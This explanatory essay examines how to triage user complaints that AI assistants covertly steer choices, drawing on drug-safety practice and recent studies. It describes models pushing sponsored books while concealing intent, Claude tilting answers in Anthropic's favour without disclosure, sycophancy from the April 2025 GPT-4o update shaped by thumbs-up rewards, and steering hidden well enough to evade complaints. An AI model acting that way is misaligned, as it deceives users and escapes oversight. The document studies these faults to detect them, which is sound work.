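# Triaging user complaints about AI steering as a source of safety signal

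## What counts as a steering complaint, and what makes one a safety signal

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to choose loans and doctors and to form political opinions. Some users suspect that an assistant is pushing them towards a particular choice or view, or withholding information, and a few of them report it to the company, a regulator or an online forum. Some of these reports are the first sign of a real fault, but many others are mistaken, blame the wrong thing or are part of a campaign. *Triage* means deciding which reports to investigate, in what order and how deeply.

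Take an invented complaint, about an invented lender:

> I have asked the assistant about remortgaging three times since the spring. Each time it recommended Harrow Lane Home Loans and never mentioned anyone cheaper. I went with Harrow Lane, and my neighbour, who borrowed the same amount elsewhere, pays £90 a month less. Somebody is obviously paying for these recommendations.

The *observation* in this letter is that in three conversations the assistant recommended Harrow Lane and named no cheaper lender. The *claim of harm* is that the borrower pays £90 a month too much as a result. The *attribution*, the cause a reporter gives for what they saw, is that somebody pays for the recommendations.

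Any of these can be right while the others are wrong. The chat logs may confirm the observation, yet the neighbour may have had a larger deposit and a rate that no lender would have offered the borrower. The £90 loss may be real, but the borrower may misremember the second conversation, having skimmed it and missed the two cheaper lenders it listed. Harrow Lane may pay the firm behind the app, but the three answers might have been the same without the money. A triage desk that accepts or rejects the whole letter will discard accurate observations because the user explained them wrongly.

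Drug regulators have long separated recording an adverse event from deciding what caused it. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2024), which governs how the EU monitors medicines after they go on sale, defines an "adverse event following immunisation" as any untoward medical occurrence after a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. If something else caused it, the event is "coincidental". A doctor can therefore record a fever after a vaccination without first determining its cause.

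Real complaints about assistants show the same mix of observation and attribution. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) analysed posts and comments by 54,014 users of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user had asked for sources on both sides of a contested topic, and ChatGPT answered that no documentation supported the conservative position. The user then searched and found a large body of peer-reviewed work, which ChatGPT dismissed as outdated, although the papers it had supplied were older. The user concluded that ChatGPT "was clearly biased". The observation is specific, and anyone with the transcript could check it. The attribution to bias is much weaker, because a failed search followed by a stubborn defence of the first answer would have read the same way. Noshin and Sultana treat the post as a demonstration that ChatGPT reframed the research along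 ideological lines, but one user's account isn't enough to show that.

### Steering and omission

*Steering* means that an AI system pushes a user's beliefs or choices towards an end that the user did not ask for and that nobody disclosed, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition leaves out intent because the user cannot see it. Other wordings imply a purpose, which a complaint like the borrower's cannot establish. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) sorts similar behaviour into ten categories of "hidden intentions", including covert commercial promotion and the suppression of alternative views. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission uses "steer" for something a company does to its system's outputs.

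Under this definition, whether an assistant is steering users depends largely on what it discloses. A bank's website assistant is steering users if it recommends the bank's own mortgages as though it had surveyed the market, but not if it tells them it covers only those mortgages.

*Omission* is steering by leaving out information that a competent, impartial answer would contain. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, likewise lists concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering. It also uses "lying by omission" to mean deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Deliberateness is again hard to see from outside, but materiality is a useful test. No answer can list every lender in the country, and leaving out one that would save the borrower £2 a month is ordinary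 editing, but if the saving were £90 a month, it would be hard to call the answer competent. People will disagree in good faith about the many cases in between, especially in politics, where they also dispute what an impartial answer contains.

A *lay report* is a complaint or account from someone without expert knowledge of AI systems. It can be a forum post or a completed form. The reporter may still be an expert in another subject. A mortgage broker, for example, can recognize which lenders were missing from an AI's answer.

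### What could have caused it

At least seven explanations fit the borrower's letter. In the table, "developer" means the company that trains the model, and "business customer" means a firm that builds its own product on that model.

| Possible cause | How it could produce the Harrow Lane complaint |
|---|---|
| Developer policy | The developer has a rule that the model should name only large, well-known lenders. |
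| Side effect of training | Harrow Lane appears often and favourably in the training text, and the model reproduces the pattern. |
| Hidden instruction from a business customer or advertiser | The firm behind the app tells the model to favour Harrow Lane, or Harrow Lane plants text in web pages that the assistant reads. |
| Software fault | The tool that looks up interest rates breaks and returns one lender's figures. |
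| Chance variation between answers | Several lenders are equally suitable, and the same name happens to come up each time. |
| The user's own prompts or stored memory | The borrower once asked for a lender with a local branch, and the assistant still applies that preference. |
| No steering at all | Harrow Lane was the cheapest lender open to this borrower. |

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a model's behaviour is policy or a side effect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that publishing a target for model behaviour helps people distinguish bugs from intended behaviour, and concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the target.

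There is good experimental evidence that a model can tilt its answers in ways the user would not know about. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst, and only the company's name changes between versions of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose the influence. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such tilt, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

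Everything but the name stayed fixed, so the observation is solid, but the cause is less certain. Betley and colleagues attribute the tilt to the model's "values", meaning preferences that follow general principles, though they infer these largely from the answers and warn of "mistaken attribution". They also note that many of the biases are small. Even researchers who control every word of the prompt hedge about the cause, so the borrower's "obviously" deserves very little weight, but this doesn't weaken the borrower's observation.

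AI companies ordinarily let business customers give a model standing instructions that the user never sees. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, directs the model to follow restrictive instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, even if the customer doesn't give one. Its example is an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that passengers don't mistake a remark about storms for a prediction of delays. If a passenger asks about the weather, Claude should say that it can't discuss it. OpenAI lets business customers go further and have the model argue one side of a question such as affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

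OpenAI promises never to intentionally use such hidden messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. The meaning of the letter therefore depends on whether the borrower used ChatGPT or a mortgage-comparison app that runs on the same model. It is unclear from the letter which product the borrower used.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) distinguishes three sources of commercial influence on an assistant's answers: advertisers who pay the platform, platforms that favour their own products, and outsiders who manipulate prompts, product descriptions or the documents an assistant retrieves. The user sees much the same answer in each case, but paid advertising calls for disclosure, self-preference for antitrust enforcement, and outside manipulation for better security.

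Qiu and Mei also surveyed company documents, current to May 2026. Companies whose major assistants carried advertising described it as labelled and visually separate from the answer. OpenAI showed advertisements below answers to some users, and Anthropic said that Claude would carry none. Qiu and Mei found no public documentation of a working system that auctions places inside the generated text. This is some evidence against the borrower's theory of a secret payment, at least if the borrower used one of these assistants directly, but companies choose what to disclose in such documents. The borrower may also have mistaken a labelled advertisement below the answer for part of it.

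Chance produces more apparent steering than people expect. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If an assistant picks at random among four equally good lenders, the probability that it names the same one in three separate conversations is 4 × (1/4)³, or one in sixteen. If a million people each ask three times, about 62,500 of them will correctly observe that the assistant named the same lender every time, even though it wasn't steering them.

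The user's own settings and chat history can also mislead. Memory and custom instructions shape answers long after the user has forgotten setting them. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may drop the older part of a very long conversation, and the user may be unaware of it. A borrower who typed "only the cheapest, please" at the start may be getting advice from a model that no longer has that sentence.

### Signal, proof and service ticket

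A *safety signal* is information that suggests a new or changed link between a system and a harm, and that justifies investigation without proving the link. The term comes from drug safety. Under the European Medicines Agency's definition, the information may come from one or more sources and must make a potentially causal association likely enough "to justify verificatory action". A known association can produce a new signal if its frequency, its severity or the group it affects has changed. If the developer already knows that its assistant over-recommends Harrow Lane, another complaint about it adds little unless it shows that the fault has spread to pensions or affects first-time buyers most.

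A signal is well short of proof. The EU procedure for medicines runs from detection of a signal through validation, confirmation, prioritisation and assessment to a recommendation. A "confirmed" signal is only one that the EU's risk assessment committee should look into, and confirmation doesn't mean that the medicine caused the harm.

A customer-service ticket concerns one customer. A support agent can apologise to the borrower, explain how to clear the assistant's memory and close the ticket to everyone's satisfaction without fixing whatever produced the recommendations. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between fixing problems report by report and using accumulated reports to evaluate the system. In one of its hypothetical cases, a nonprofit collects reports from loan applicants who suspect a bank's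 algorithm of discrimination. Together, the reports might show something no single applicant could, that the bank turns down financially healthy Black applicants at a higher rate. The nonprofit could then start gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

Dai and colleagues hold that one bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system, while many similar ones may. That seems right as a default, but a single report can sometimes be enough, and probably more often for AI assistants than for medicines, because checking is so much easier. An investigator can put the borrower's question to the assistant a hundred times in an afternoon, provided the same version is still running, whereas a doctor can't give a patient the same drug a hundred times to see how often the rash appears. When a check is easier to run, a report doesn't have to be as convincing to justify it.

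### Why omission is the hardest case

Users can look up a false statement that an assistant makes, but nothing on the screen shows them that it left out a lender. The borrower found out from a neighbour, and the Reddit user found out from an independent literature search. A user with no such outside source wouldn't know there was anything to complain about.

Qiu and Mei give a formal account of commercial influence that shows what the user lacks. They define it as a difference between two probabilities, which for the mortgage case would be:

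P(Harrow Lane recommended | intervention, user, context) − P(Harrow Lane recommended | no intervention, user, context)

The "intervention" is whatever serves the commercial interest, such as a hidden instruction. The borrower has three answers from the system they used, but none that it would have given the same person in the same situation without the intervention. Nobody can calculate the difference without both sets of answers, and most users have no way to get the second.

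A user who suspects steering can sometimes recover the missing options by asking for them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models under instructions that favoured a sponsored option. Ten open-source models recommended that option in 46.9% of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so in 53%. Adding a short request for a comparison to the user's prompt cut the rate to 1% for the open-source models and to zero in 200 trials for the OpenAI ones. This is little help to borrowers who trust the assistant, because they have no reason to add the request. It can also mislead investigators, since someone who checks the Harrow Lane complaint by asking the assistant to compare all available lenders may get an exemplary answer and wrongly dismiss the report.

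### From exposure to action

A tilted answer goes through eight stages before it is corrected: exposed, noticed, attributed, reported, sorted, aggregated, tested and acted on. Cases drop out along the way. For example, if Harrow Lane's undeserved recommendation reaches 10,000 borrowers, one in a hundred notices anything odd, and one in a hundred of those writes in, there will be only one letter.

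Whether and where users report a problem depends on what they think caused it. A borrower who blames the lender will complain to the lender, and the company behind the assistant may never hear of it. One who suspects a political motive may write to a legislator, and one who blames bad luck won't complain at all.

Whoever receives the letter sorts it by separating what the borrower observed from the borrower's theory about it, and by judging how urgent it is. They then compare it with other letters about the same assistant to see whether Harrow Lane comes up repeatedly. An obvious fault can get through all of this in about a week, as the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 did, but Dai and colleagues point out that complaints on social media over-represent problems that make good posts, and a slightly expensive mortgage is not one of them. The next step is to test whether the assistant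 favours the lender, and under what conditions. Depending on the result, the developer may retrain the model, the firm behind the app may withdraw an instruction, or someone may write back to the borrower to explain that Harrow Lane was the cheapest lender available.

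## How much steering users notice and report

When an assistant covertly pushes a product, most users don't notice. The best measurement so far comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which reports two experiments whose predictions and methods were registered in advance. In all, 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the United States each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books it showed them to treat as sponsored, without telling them. Readers would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time if nothing influenced them.

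Some readers used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books at the top of the results (*search placement*). The rest talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In *chat placement*, the assistant showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In *chat persuasion*, it had instructions to push the sponsored book hard and never disclose that it was doing so. In *labelled persuasion*, it still pushed the book hard, but readers saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label. In *concealed persuasion*, it had instructions to steer readers without arousing suspicion.

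Afterwards, the readers said whether the recommendations had seemed biased, and those who said yes picked the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of a reader's picks that were sponsored, averaged across all readers, with a zero for each reader who reported no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Accuracy among those who reported bias |
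|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 24.4% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 37.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 80.1% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 87.3% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 68.0% |

Readers chose sponsored books nearly three times as often under chat persuasion as under search placement, and fewer than one in four reported any bias. A model that concealed its intent persuaded fewer people, but its readers still chose sponsored books at about twice the chance rate, and only 14.6% of them reported bias. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and concealed conditions a few weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the two batches aren't strictly randomised. The five models did not differ significantly.

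The models did much of this by underselling the other books. Under chat persuasion, they were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to unsponsored books than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to give the unsponsored books flat, perfunctory descriptions. These two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did, although this is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. The result still weakens the hope that users will catch omissions, because every book stayed on the screen and the models rarely said anything false about the sponsored ones, which left readers little to object to.

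Readers who used the assistant also rated the experience higher than those who used the search page. When offered a dollar instead of the book, readers whom a model had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others did. Even after the researchers explained the scheme and identified the sponsored books, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in each persuasion condition. Few of these people would have complained, and users' ratings of their conversations can also fail to reveal steering.

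The experiment differs from ordinary use in ways that could make readers either more or less likely to notice steering. Salvi and colleagues asked readers directly about bias and recruited only people who had agreed to take part in research involving deception, so these readers were probably more suspicious than most. But they also asked readers not to look the books up elsewhere, which removed the main way of discovering a bad recommendation. The stakes were also low, and someone borrowing £200,000 presumably checks more carefully than someone picking a novel, though the borrower in the Harrow Lane letter found out only by talking to a neighbour.

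### Suspicion without persuasion

A noticing rate means little unless one knows how many people would have suspected bias anyway. In the two placement conditions, where readers saw neutral descriptions and no model tried to persuade them, 11.7% and 10.7% reported bias. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% did, which is not significantly different from either figure.

Some of the suspicion under placement may have been accurate, because the sponsored books did come first. Under search placement it looks mostly like guesswork, because the 47 readers who reported bias picked sponsored books 24.4% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Under chat placement the figure was 37.6%, so a few readers had probably spotted the ordering. Under concealed persuasion it was 68.0%, far above what guessing would produce, though that rests on only 59 people. An investigator can therefore learn very little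 from a complaint that an assistant is biased, and much more from one that names the lender it favoured.

The standard way to measure false suspicion in a drug trial is to give some patients a placebo. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators, who didn't know which patients had received the drug, blamed five deaths on the treatment, but three of those patients had received the placebo. Every condition in Salvi and colleagues' study involved some promotion, so it had no equivalent of a placebo group, and the placement conditions are the closest substitute.

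### Noticing without reporting

Answering a survey question takes much less initiative than making a report. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) came closer to measuring reports. In the study, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with an AI assistant. Each of the assistant's messages had a small flag button that participants could press if they thought the message was manipulative. Ten of the assistant's 28 turns followed a script that called for a manipulative move, such as attaching a compliment to a suggestion or giving a glowing description of a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative.

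The researchers split the participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. For the other two, software monitored the conversation and warned participants when it detected a tactic. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to answer it in writing.

The median participant in every group flagged none of the scripted turns, and 120 of the 150 participants never flagged one. Groups flagged between 0.7% and 10.7% of scripted turns on average, and the group that had no help flagged 3.7%. The briefings may have raised the rate somewhat, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and with 30 people per group the study could detect only large effects.

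The most instructive groups received live warnings, in which an animated dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the participant to think again. The dog missed slightly more than one in ten scripted turns, so these participants were warned about nearly nine in ten. Even so, they flagged only 4.3% of the scripted turns if they could dismiss the warning and 0.7% if they had to answer it. They may have disagreed with the warnings, or thought a flag was redundant once the dog had barked.

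Participants did act on the warnings, however. Those who could dismiss them followed 53.7% of the assistant's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for unaided participants. Only 13% picked the worse, more expensive hotel, compared with half of the unaided group. Users who protect themselves this way don't show up in any complaint system.

Flagging also varied with the tactic. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Participants flagged 4.0% of the sycophantic turns and complied with 77.0% of them, the highest compliance for any tactic. They were most likely to flag the assistant's claims to human feelings or memories, at 14.0%, but still complied 73.3% of the time. Compliance was lowest, at 29.3%, when the assistant favoured one brand over another. Participants then saw two named options and, for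 the hotels, could check the ratings themselves.

The 77.0% is hard to interpret because "compliance" with sycophancy meant accepting a suggestion that came with a compliment, and nobody measured how many people would have accepted the same suggestion without one. A participant who simply liked the idea of a morning at the Louvre would count as having complied. The assistant also improvised its wording and did not always deliver the scripted manipulation. When two of the researchers separately checked a sample of 51 scripted turns, each found the manipulation in 45, but both found it in only 40. Some of the turns that participants failed to flag therefore contained little to flag. The tasks were also hypothetical, so nobody had to pay for the hotel. These weaknesses could explain some of the failure to flag manipulation, but probably not a median of zero in all five groups.

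### What gives an assistant away

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how Reddit users who noticed sycophancy had recognized it. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* had studied the same users.

The most common sign users noticed was stock praise. They learned to distrust answers that opened with "Perfect" or "Excellent", and some saw closing offers of further help as a trick to keep them talking. Others relied on what they already knew. For example, a start-up founder gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. Users also asked Claude or Gemini the same question, checked books or search engines, or compared ChatGPT with its earlier versions. Others noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they rephrased a question, which one user reported on subjects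 from dental care to cars.

Each of these methods catches some faults and misses others. Praise is easy to notice, but an assistant can steer users without it, for example by leaving out a cheaper lender. A founder can use their own knowledge to test what an assistant says about business plans, but not what it says about a medicine. Comparison with another source is the only one of these methods that would reliably expose an omission, and it requires a user who is already suspicious, or at least thorough. Reversed answers are ambiguous because chance variation also produces them.

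Complaints will therefore over-represent steering with an obvious style. If a developer trained a model to stop praising every question, users would lose the clue they rely on most, whether or not the model had also stopped agreeing with them. The book experiment offers a faint parallel. Its concealment instructions included keeping descriptions similar in length, and the share of readers who sensed bias fell.

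Users who recognize sycophancy don't always complain about it. Some Reddit users valued it, particularly people who were isolated or recovering from trauma, and several compared it to a therapist's unconditional acceptance. Others wrote custom instructions to suppress it, learned to skip the compliments or moved to another assistant. Some blamed it on training that rewards agreeable answers, and others on a plan to keep subscribers hooked. A few blamed users for wanting to hear that they were right, which leaves nobody to complain to.

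None of this can show how common sycophancy is. Noshin and colleagues gathered 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by searching the forum for 73 keywords, including "flattery", "bias" and "sycophantic", so they selected discussions in which somebody had probably already noticed something. By counting words from prepared lists, they estimated that 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10.0% positive ones, but they acknowledged that such counts are not true prevalence. These are also percentages of what people wrote on the forum, whereas calculating a rate of sycophancy would require the number of people or conversations exposed. The forum's membership of 11.2 million can't replace that number, because many members never post and nobody knows how often each of them uses ChatGPT or what it tells them.

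Reddit users are also younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the general public. The forum provides no independent way to check whether a user who said ChatGPT was flattering them was right, and the assistant may have accurately praised a good idea. Forum posts do show what users look for and how they phrase it, which helps in designing a reporting form.

### Underreporting in medicine

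*Underreporting* is the gap between the number of harmful events and the number reported. Drug safety researchers have measured it far more thoroughly than anyone has for AI. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the adverse reactions researchers found through intensive searches with those reported to official systems. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. The median was still 85% in the 19 studies that looked at specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

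The 94% underreporting figure is twenty years old, but later reviews have tended to examine why people don't report rather than re-estimate it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, updated a review of the knowledge and attitudes behind underreporting. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, still cite the 94%. Reporting rates vary widely between individual studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, where about 4% of cases were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. So 94% is best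 treated as a typical figure with a very wide spread around it.

Users probably report steering by AI assistants less reliably than patients and doctors report drug reactions, because a steered user has no visible symptom and nobody to consult. A patient with a rash can see it and show it to a doctor trained to recognize drug reactions. Even then, *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that a reaction clinicians recognize at the bedside may never reach the national reporting system.

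Patients resemble users more closely than doctors do, but there is little research on them. Costa and colleagues found only 13 studies and no overall rate of underreporting. In ten of them, patients hadn't reported a reaction because they didn't recognize it, or didn't know that they could report it or how to. Other patients assumed that any medicine on sale must be safe, or found reporting too much trouble. Where education made a difference, better-educated patients reported more. If AI users behave similarly, the people who complain will differ from those an assistant steers, and a fault that mainly affects less-educated users will look smaller than it is.

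### How many reports would be true

Suppose an assistant has 50 million users and covertly steers a million of them. A rough calculation shows what complaints the company would receive.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Users steered | 1 million | Assumed |
| Users not steered | 49 million | Assumed |
| Steered users who suspect it | 14.6% | Measured by Salvi and colleagues under concealed persuasion |
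| Other users who wrongly suspect it | 2% | Assumed |
| Users with a suspicion who report it | 1% in both groups | Assumed |

True reports: 1,000,000 × 14.6% × 1% = 1,460

False reports: 49,000,000 × 2% × 1% = 9,800

Share of reports that are true: 1,460 ÷ (1,460 + 9,800) ≈ 13%

Steered users are seven times as likely to be suspicious as unsteered users, but there are 49 times as many unsteered users, so most reports are false. Only 1,460 of the million steered users report the steering. About 99.85% therefore don't report it, compared with the 94% underreporting that Hazell and Shakir found for adverse drug reactions.

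The 1% reporting rate doesn't affect the 13% share. If 6% of suspicious users reported, there would be six times as many reports of both kinds, and the share would stay the same. It would change only if the two groups reported at different rates, for example because people with a real loss to describe were more persistent than people with a political grievance, or the reverse.

The most important assumption is the 2% false-report rate, and the book experiment gives reason to doubt it. Under chat placement, 10.7% of readers reported bias even though the assistant had described every book neutrally. At that rate, there would be 52,430 false reports, and 2.7% of all reports would be true. Since 2% of all users are steered in this example, an investigator who picked reports at random would find steered users only slightly more often than one who picked users at random.

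That is probably too gloomy. The researchers' direct question will have prompted some readers to say yes who wouldn't have thought of it themselves, and it may have inflated false suspicion more than true suspicion. Ordinary users also haven't signed up for research involving deception. But the same question must have inflated the 14.6% too, and the calculation depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 7.3 with the assumed 2% and about 1.4 with the measured 10.7%. Nobody has measured either rate among people using an assistant for their own purposes, so the 13% illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate.

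Reports are worth checking even if few of them are true. If 13% are true, an investigator checking reports at random would need to check about eight to find a true one. If 2.7% are true, the number rises to about 37. Both are feasible because the checks take little effort. One confirmed case may also reveal the fault behind the other 1,459.

### What silence is worth

The same arithmetic explains why the lack of a noticeable rise in complaints is poor evidence that an assistant is safe. Under the 2% assumption, 50 million users would send 10,000 false reports with no steering, and steering a million of them would raise the total to 11,260. With 10.7% in place of 2%, the total would rise from 53,500 to 53,890. That increase of less than 1% would be lost in ordinary weekly variation, so a company that tracked only the number of complaints could easily miss a million steered users.

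Smaller groups may produce no reports. If the assistant steers 1,000 users, perhaps first-time buyers in one region, the expected number of true reports is 1.46, and there is nearly a one-in-four chance that nobody reports it. A lack of reports is some evidence against a fault that would be both widespread and obvious. If a million users had an assistant that praised one lender as effusively and openly as the models did under chat persuasion, the same assumptions would give 2,230 true reports, and it would be surprising to receive none.

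Comparing complaints between products, or between versions of one product, is also risky, because users may complain less about steering that is better hidden. In the book experiment, 39.9% of readers reported bias when the assistant carried warnings and labels, 22.3% when it pushed sponsored books without disclosing the sponsorship, and 14.6% when it also tried to avoid notice. The labelled assistant drew the most suspicion even though it alone disclosed the sponsorship and, on the definition used here, wasn't steering readers at all. If complaints about an assistant fall by a third after an update, the developer may have fixed the fault, or the new model may be better at hiding it.

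## Feedback channels run by AI companies

AI companies receive complaints through rating buttons, report buttons, support desks, safety mailboxes and *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Their staff also read social media. None of these channels exists mainly to detect steering, and each tends to lose steering complaints in a different way.

| Channel | What reaches the company | Who handles it, and for what | How a steering complaint gets lost |
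|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A rating for a conversation | Training and testing teams, to improve the model and compare versions | Steered users who like the answer press thumbs up |
| Report button | One answer, usually with a category of violation | Moderators and automatic filters, to enforce content rules | Leaving out a cheaper lender breaks no content rule |
| Support ticket | An account in the user's own words | Support agents and automatic replies, to solve one customer's problem | The agent closes the ticket without passing it on |
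| Safety mailbox or bug bounty | A description of a flaw, preferably one that others can reproduce | Safety or security engineers, to repair that flaw | The user has only a suspicion and a few screenshots |
| Social media | Public posts | Any employee who happens to see them | The complaint is too dull to spread |

### Thumbs ratings and the April 2025 update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

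The thumbs button probably contributed to the sycophancy. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several *reward signals*, such as correctness and safety, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

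Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a poor business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w relative to the main one, the totals are:

Frank answer: 0.8 + 0.3w

Flattering answer: 0.5 + 0.9w

The frank answer wins when w is below 0.5, and the flattering answer wins when it is above. A developer who wanted frank answers could raise w past 0.5 without noticing. OpenAI did not give its weights, and said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift.

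OpenAI also uses thumbs ratings to test new models before release. It gives the model to a small number of users and compares versions on these ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update, but that was weak reassurance because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company therefore gave more weight to its good quantitative results than to the testers' vague unease, a decision it later described as wrong.

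Users then began complaining in public that ChatGPT was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and thanked the people who had spoken up.

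Dai and colleagues argue that OpenAI caught the fault because it made for viral posts. It seemed to affect everyone, so people with very different interests could produce examples, which were often funny or alarming. Some posters had invented odd prompts to see what ChatGPT would praise, rather than reporting ordinary use. The argument is plausible, though OpenAI was also watching internal signals and may have acted on those too.

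Public posts can still reveal less obvious trends if somebody looks for them. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Anyone monitoring the forum could have seen this almost as it happened. A year later, OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus for the company.

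After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability or personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, let volunteers try some models early, publish the known limitations of each update, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

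Most of these changes apply before a launch. OpenAI also planned to let users adjust their own ChatGPT through real-time feedback, and was exploring ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback" on its default behaviour. These might give users a product they like better, but neither lets them report a suspected fault.

### What users rate highly

There is evidence that thumbs ratings have a more general problem than any weighting mistake in the April update. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for *disempowerment potential*, which a conversation has if it could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. This is broader than steering because it includes people who ask Claude to make their decisions. The closest match to steering is the potential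 for false beliefs, which at the moderate level covers validating questionable beliefs and giving biased information.

In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across subject areas.

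Ratings also varied with what users had realised. Where the transcript suggested that a user had adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-up ratings was again above the baseline. Where users had acted against their own values or accepted a judgment that wasn't theirs, the share was substantially below the baseline, and users often expressed regret. In the larger sample, for example, some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then told Claude "it wasn't me". Thumbs ratings seem to reflect harm once the user has recognised it. The borrower might have given all three Harrow Lane answers a thumbs-up and learned about the £90 months later.

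A company that looks for steering among its thumbs-down ratings may therefore miss most of it. In an invented example, users rate 10,000 conversations and give 80% a thumbs-up. Of the 500 with disempowerment potential, 85% get a thumbs-up.

Share of all rated conversations affected: 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5%

Share of thumbs-down conversations affected: 75 ÷ 2,000 = 3.75%

A safety team would find more of these cases by reading rated conversations at random than by reading only the ones that users disliked.

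The study has several limitations. Users rated whole conversations, so the ratings don't show which answer a user liked or how that user would have rated a less flattering one. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Claude classified the conversations, although more than 95% of its severity ratings fell within one level of a human's. Most transcripts don't show what happened afterwards, so the main result concerns potential rather than actual harm.

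Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, but they couldn't identify the cause. Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so users had fewer ordinary failures to rate and other problems made up a larger share of the total. A company that tracked only that share could mistake a drop in ordinary failures for a rise in disempowerment potential.

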